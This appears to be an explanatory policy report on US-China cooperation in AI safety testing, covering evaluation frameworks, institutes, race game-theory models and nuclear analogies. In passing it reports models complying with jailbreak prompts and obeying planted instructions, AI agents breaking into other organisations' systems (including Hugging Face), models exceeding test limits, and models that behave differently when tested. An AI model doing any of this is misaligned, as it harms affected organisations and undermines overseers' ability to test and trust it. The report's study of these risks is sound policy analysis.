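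Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied its framework to Chinese and American models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that none had crossed a red line, although most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The February 2026 edition added 17 harder scenarios to test whether a model can carry out cyber attacks on its own.

The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* from Concordia AI and Z.AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter thresholds for open-weight models because their developers cannot check users' identities, filter answers or close accounts after release. It also recommends that developers judge a model by what a well-funded attacker could make it do after retraining it, rather than rely on its refusals at release.

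In 2026, Z.AI cited dual-use risks and released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own servers. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Scientists who met in London that April had asked for delays of this kind. Z.AI lost some time in a market where Chinese developers compete on openness, so the delay is better evidence of commitment than signing a statement. However, Z.AI imposed the limit on itself and can drop it for the next model.

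The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because a shutdown matters most when a system is already out of control, and a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Joint tests and tests without the rival

In December 2024 the American and British safety institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. Both had access to the model before its release, and they examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the wider network of institutes used two testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a pilot exercise.

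There is no public record of American and Chinese government bodies testing a model together. The American organisers did not invite China to the network's San Francisco meeting, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

American officials have tested Chinese models unilaterally. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American institute, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the prompts were designed to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in material they were reading. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model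 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

These results are useful, and the difference in safeguards is too large to ignore. But US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, and the report also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. A Chinese regulator could therefore easily dismiss it as advertising for American products. The same 94% result would have been much harder to dismiss if the two countries had chosen the questions together and each had run them on its own computers.

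The two sides also have unequal access to each other's models. Americans can study the internals of a Chinese open-weight model and retrain it, but Chinese testers can only send prompts to the leading American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. Keeping the weights private helps protect them from theft but makes the developers' safety claims harder for China to check.

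Testing software is easier to share between countries. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Britain's Inspect, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and offers its own tools, with more than 25 sets of test data, on its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page. This exchange is possible because both institutions publish their software for everyone. It does not include the most sensitive tests for weapons and hacking, which testers keep secret so that criminals and developers cannot study the questions.

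### China's AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name, which includes the term "research network" and puts development before safety, is a better description. The founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* found that an official list of summit events labelled it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and that its website was only in English.

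At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, CnAISDA gathered more than 70 people, including members of American and British delegations, for a closed discussion of safety tests and how countries might recognise each other's standards. Andrew Yao introduced his team's work on automating evaluations there, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The meeting was still an exchange of views, though about test methods.

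The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that CnAISDA was not built to test frontier models. Its members do that work separately. CAICT, one of its members, has run safety tests since April 2024, and its 2026 round covers coding models and AI on smartphones, among other things, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A foreign institute that wanted a joint test would therefore need to partner with one of the members, and CnAISDA would make the introduction.

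CnAISDA also lacks authority over companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the drafting of the official AI Safety Governance Framework, and two bodies under the regulator issued it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The third version came out in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Test results are more likely to change Chinese rules if they reach the regulator.

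The American side has a similar split between testers and rule-makers, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI's skills are closer to those of Shanghai AI Laboratory than to those of CnAISDA, but CAISI is a government body and the laboratory is formally a non-profit organisation. A workable joint test would need at least two institutions from each country.

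### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of safety research would be least risky for rivals to work on together. They considered whether joint work might make everyone's AI more powerful, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give a rival a chance to do damage. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Field | Could it make AI more powerful? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner do damage? |
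|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly not, since it confirms existing claims | Yes, about chips and data centres | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols and good practice | No, since it writes down existing knowledge | Little, if the parties avoid sensitive subjects | Not directly, though states may bend standards their way |
| Shared infrastructure | Somewhat, since the same tools serve ordinary AI development | Sometimes, about national facilities | Yes, by misusing or tampering with shared computers |
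| Evaluations | Indirectly, and some techniques would help a rival | Yes, for tests of weapons or hacking | Yes, if joint tests require access to models |

They judged verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations carry a particular risk because testers who share their methods for drawing out a model's best performance may help a rival improve its models. For example, asking a model to think step by step began as one of these methods, and companies have since built it into their products.

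This ranking fits the record fairly well, because the two countries have converged on frameworks and have not tested models together. However, the study covers only the risks of cooperation. A joint test of whether models produce biased content would be safe and fairly easy to arrange, but the two governments most need to agree on tests for weapons and loss of control. Protocols score well partly because they require only knowledge that both sides already have.

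The United States and the Soviet Union shared more than that during the Cold War. In the early 1960s the Americans gave the Soviets the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accident on either side could have started a war. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to check methods for verifying a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can yet measure safety in percentages, but a method for detecting deception in a model would be a good candidate for sharing.

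*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the two countries mean the same thing by safety. It compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly national policies and company papers, collected in April 2024. Researchers who could read both languages marked 430 passages by the risk or type of rule they discussed, and two of the researchers independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic. The study left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own public.

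| Agreement | On risks | On ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Bias, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, systems that nobody can explain | Audits, licences, watermarks, model evaluations and adversarial tests |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, trial schemes and controls on inputs such as chips |

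Agreement is strongest on goals that require the fewest concessions, such as reliable software, which nobody opposes. Several measures that an inspectorate would depend on, such as disclosure and controls on inputs, are in the bottom row.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the Chinese and American sides could use the same words for different ideas. CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while American officials asked how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference.

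The sample included 13 Chinese company documents but only three American ones. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked before the study appeared. Since then the Chinese side has moved closer to American concerns. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Washington had spent much of the previous year dismantling Biden's safety policies, but by May it was reviving tests of models before release, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, which pointed out the parallel with Chinese practice.

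### Mythos and the copying dispute

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. These capabilities gave both governments a pressing reason to talk.

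It also gave them less to share. Anthropic already refused to serve companies under Chinese control, so Chinese defenders could not use its best tool for finding software flaws. They still benefit from repairs to open-source software used worldwide, but software that only Chinese banks or power stations run does not get those repairs. By July, DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference described "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models".

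Help sometimes crossed the border without any agreement. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, an open model from Z.AI helped to contain them, according to a commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. The defenders could download the model for free without asking anyone in China. This is a good argument for open weights, although attackers can download them too.

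No government has announced an exchange of data about such incidents. At a Brookings discussion in October, Kyle Chan of its China centre proposed "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that change their behaviour when they detect a test, as China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Chan's proposal looks easier, because engineers could compare how each country would have classified the Hugging Face break-in without revealing anything new.

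The American accusations of copying in September 2026 did not stop the official talks, but they are a bigger obstacle to joint tests. A company that copies a model sends it a huge number of questions and trains on the answers. A safety tester also sends thousands of questions and keeps the answers. The two can look much the same to the developer, so few American developers would now give a Chinese laboratory early access to a new model.

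A joint test could avoid this problem by using a Chinese open-weight model. American and Chinese testers could each download GLM-5.3, run the same questions and compare results, and neither side would gain access to anything it did not already have. Such a test would soon be somewhat relevant to the frontier, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones. China announced new export controls on AI technology in the autumn of 2026, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end the release of open weights.

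## Whether rivals have reason to cooperate

China and the United States could run the same tests on a public model while giving up very little. They would give up much more by letting inspectors into a data centre or holding back a stronger model, and a government will do either only if it expects to end up better off than it would by acting alone.

### The argument for cooperation

1. Some AI accidents would harm both countries, whichever of them built the system.
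2. Neither country can prevent all such accidents by itself.
3. Racing to build stronger AI makes them more likely.
4. Cooperation can slow or steer the race at a price both governments would accept.

Events in 2026 support the first premise, but only by extension. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Gemini, from Google, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. None of these incidents seriously harmed both countries, but a more capable agent could, because it can reach computers anywhere.

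The second premise follows if both countries can build such systems. Even if American companies prevented all their own accidents, the United States would still be exposed to accidents at the Chinese company Moonshot. A country could avoid this exposure only by stopping the other from building frontier models at all, which American chip export controls have not done.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building very advanced AI is faster and easier for those who ignore safety. A race would therefore leave less time to make such systems controllable and draw money away from that work. Officials might even accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Competition can also improve safety, since customers dislike unreliable products, but they rarely pay a company to reduce a danger to other countries.

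Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise.

### The argument against

Opponents of cooperation say that a lead in AI will decide the wider contest, that China will not keep its word, and that talks leak knowledge or give China more time. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a Chinese survey of the American debate, gives examples. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, sees some use in safety talks but wants tighter export controls to maximize the American lead. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says past technology talks with China involved much process but little substance.

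Estimates of the American lead in AI differ. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May 2026 that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford index that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A lead of a few months might be decisive if the leader could use its AI to build better AI faster than anyone could copy it. It would matter much less if new abilities took years to reach factories and armies.

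Chinese companies could catch up during a pause in AI development. Talks alone raise little of that worry, because Washington has kept tightening its chip controls while talking.

Leaks are a risk, but negotiators can limit it. Singer suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialised biological knowledge.

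### The same choice with two sets of numbers

Suppose each country either restrains its frontier development or races. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Washington thinks Beijing will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, so *p* must exceed 2/3. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but both will race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to restrain itself.

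If the lone racer's gain rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. Washington would race even if it were certain that China would not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up with 2 instead of 4.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by measuring a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that definition, any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula leaves out disasters that would hit both countries, so it cannot rule out that fear of such a disaster would change their choice.

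The results from the second set of numbers change considerably if a race, by one country or both, has a chance *r* of ending in a catastrophe worth −10 to each. A lone racer then expects 5(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 5 − 15*r*, which falls below 4 once *r* passes about 7%. At a 5% risk, racing is still always the better choice. At 10%, restraint is better if the probability that the other side will reciprocate is above 78%, and at 15% it need only be above 58%. Two officials with the same values and the same opinion of China could therefore give opposite advice because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 15%.

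Under the model's assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two, a government that is certain its rival will race gains nothing by holding back, however high the risk. If a second racer added enough danger, pausing alone could make sense.

An agreement can change the numbers too. Verification gives each side more reason to expect restraint from the other. Early warning of cheating helps the country that kept its promise, because it can resume work before it has fallen far behind. If that raised its payoff from 0 to 1 in the first table, the required probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. If the lone racer's gain were 5 and the model included no disaster, the same improvement would not make restraint the better choice. In that case, the agreement would also have to reduce the gain from cheating, for instance by cutting off the cheat's supply of chips.

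### What models of a race add

The table does not cover how carefully a country races. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) focuses on that choice. In its model, *n* teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

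Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

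*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*),

or full safety if the result is above 1. For two teams and *μ* = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity always improves safety. More knowledge about capabilities can reduce it, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. Leading developers today know roughly how capable their own models are, so the last two rows are the realistic ones. On these numbers, sharing information about capabilities makes moderate rivals safer but has no effect on safety when the rivals are bitter enemies.

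A later model by Fudenberg and Koh reaches a different conclusion about information from Armstrong's. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, but holding back is harder when they can't see each other's capabilities. The models probably differ because Armstrong's teams each choose only once, whereas firms that keep adjusting their speed can respond when they see a rival accelerate. China and the United States can also keep adjusting their speed, which favours monitoring.

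Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two governments that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, but they race if they fear losing more, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the situation resembles the first table, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A bigger American lead could therefore make a pause easier for Washington but less attractive to Beijing.

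Roussel and colleagues find more room for a pause when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. They concede that this room looks limited at present. Their 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, whose opinions differ widely. Two members of the group work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

All of these models simplify who is racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be players. A president's promise of restraint has little effect if he cannot make his country's companies keep it.

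### Five strategies

Singer wants talks that are limited to extreme risks and involve no concessions. He rejects both a trade of "chips for safety" and a grand bargain to end the AI competition. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua takes much the same view of the incident channel. This approach risks little, but it barely changes the payoffs and can only make each side slightly better at predicting the other.

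Shavit was open to trading chip controls for verified limits. The Fudan scholars Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity", but they expect small steps rather than a sweeping deal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

The United States may also be less able to trade chips for concessions on AI safety, because Beijing is reluctant to accept the chips. Fudan University notes that by May 2026 Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Beijing disliked the conditions, which included paying the US government a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing. Chinese designs made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments within China in 2025.

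Others would secure a lead before negotiating. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies gain a clear lead, slow their adversaries' access to chips, and then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined them. He has since called for slowing frontier development so that safety research can catch up. President Trump has put the case for winning more bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a rival that hears this plan has good reason to race harder, so the leader may never feel far enough ahead to stop.

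Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that a state which saw a rival close to dominating AI would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if necessary, by attacking data centres, and that each side would hold back because it knew this. The threat lowers the lone racer's payoff in the table without requiring any trust. But a state has to detect the project in time and judge correctly how close it is to success. The victim could also mistake a runaway AI agent for sabotage, or sabotage for the start of a war.

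In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a ban before another "warning shot". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. In China, Zeng Yi, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, said in April 2026 that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough and no practical way to do it. Supporters of a ban generally consider the risk so high that racing looks bad even for the winner. They still need a way to verify the ban, and much of the equipment for that does not exist yet.

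### Is China sincere?

Whether a government fears losing control of AI is a separate question from whether it would keep an agreement on AI. It could break the agreement despite sincere fear, or keep it out of self-interest while caring little about the danger.

The best recent evidence of Chinese fear about AI is an essay published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival, and that no single country could manage such risks alone. These claims are the first two premises for cooperation. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November, so its first publication was not a mistake.

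*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the language on existential risk in an essay in a Chinese journal the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. It criticises export controls and exclusive clubs, and recommends starting with low-sensitivity subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on flood forecasts might build some trust, but it would not directly address the danger the essay describes.

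MIRI, which advocates international limits on AI, has collected similar statements by senior officials. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition", and Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that governments must keep improving their measures to forestall loss of control. MIRI was looking for promising signals, so its collection is not evidence of how typical such statements are.

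Chinese policy and business offer evidence both for and against a reason to cooperate. Beijing's latest AI safety framework warns that the technology may start to accelerate itself (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, yet it wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Chinese leaders may be seriously worried, but they have not yet told these companies to stop.

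China's record in talks gives sceptics further reason to doubt that it would cooperate. Singer recalls that the Americans took technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese mainly sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. In 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets. Security companies saw such intrusions fall sharply at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

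The nuclear record is less one-sided. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there. Chinese and American experts still met at the centre in July 2026. The meeting suggests that Chinese institutions are willing to maintain technical contacts, at least where the work is unofficial and the subject is familiar.

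China's record thus gives little reason to trust an unverified promise, especially one it could gain from secretly breaking, but it does not show that talks are useless. An agreement to report runaway agents would mostly help China, so China would have reason to comply even if it were not especially honest.

### Is the United States?

The United States does little better on the same test. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Trump revoked Biden's order on frontier AI, and in the autumn of 2026 he rejected working with Xi on AI, then promised "joint guardrails" less than two months later. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that any American promise would survive the next election or even last a month.

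However, the Trump administration has set up a review of new models before release, which Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund describes as voluntary in name only. The administration presumably makes American companies wait because it believes there is some danger.

American officials, though, want something narrower than restraint from talks. In May 2026 Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and said that the United States would put its own values into AI standards and "roll those out to the world". Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, supports dialogue because it shows Washington what China is doing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her saying that without it the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.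 Her argument may persuade American hawks to accept talks, but it would also confirm Chinese hawks' suspicions.

### Locks for the other side's bombs

In the best-known case of one rival helping another with safety, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, a lock for nuclear weapons. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines this kind of cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that the United States may again want its competitors to be safer, and that earlier contact between experts can make it possible to help them.

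The comparison with locks on bombs supports the claim that enemies can share an interest in preventing accidents. But the technologies differ, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, while a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. RAND therefore thinks it is safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on subjects such as incident reporting and procedures for managing risk.

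China's request for help with the locks in the early 1990s is a less encouraging case. The Clinton administration refused because the details might have revealed too much about American weapon designs. Later that decade, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on securing nuclear material, but the programme ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to the nuclear field and eager to learn. In AI, China is a close competitor, so Washington would probably be even more suspicious of a Chinese request for help.

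In the 1960s, American engineers had a working lock for nuclear weapons and knew what it would prevent. No American or Chinese laboratory yet has a proven way to control an AI system much more capable than its makers, so for now the two countries could share only partial methods and research that might lead to better ones.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that the nuclear analogy hides real differences between the technologies and treats the contest between China and the United States as a second Cold War in which nobody else matters. In the early 1960s two governments controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, but companies build frontier AI models, and anyone can download an open one. Even a perfect agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore leave many people outside it.
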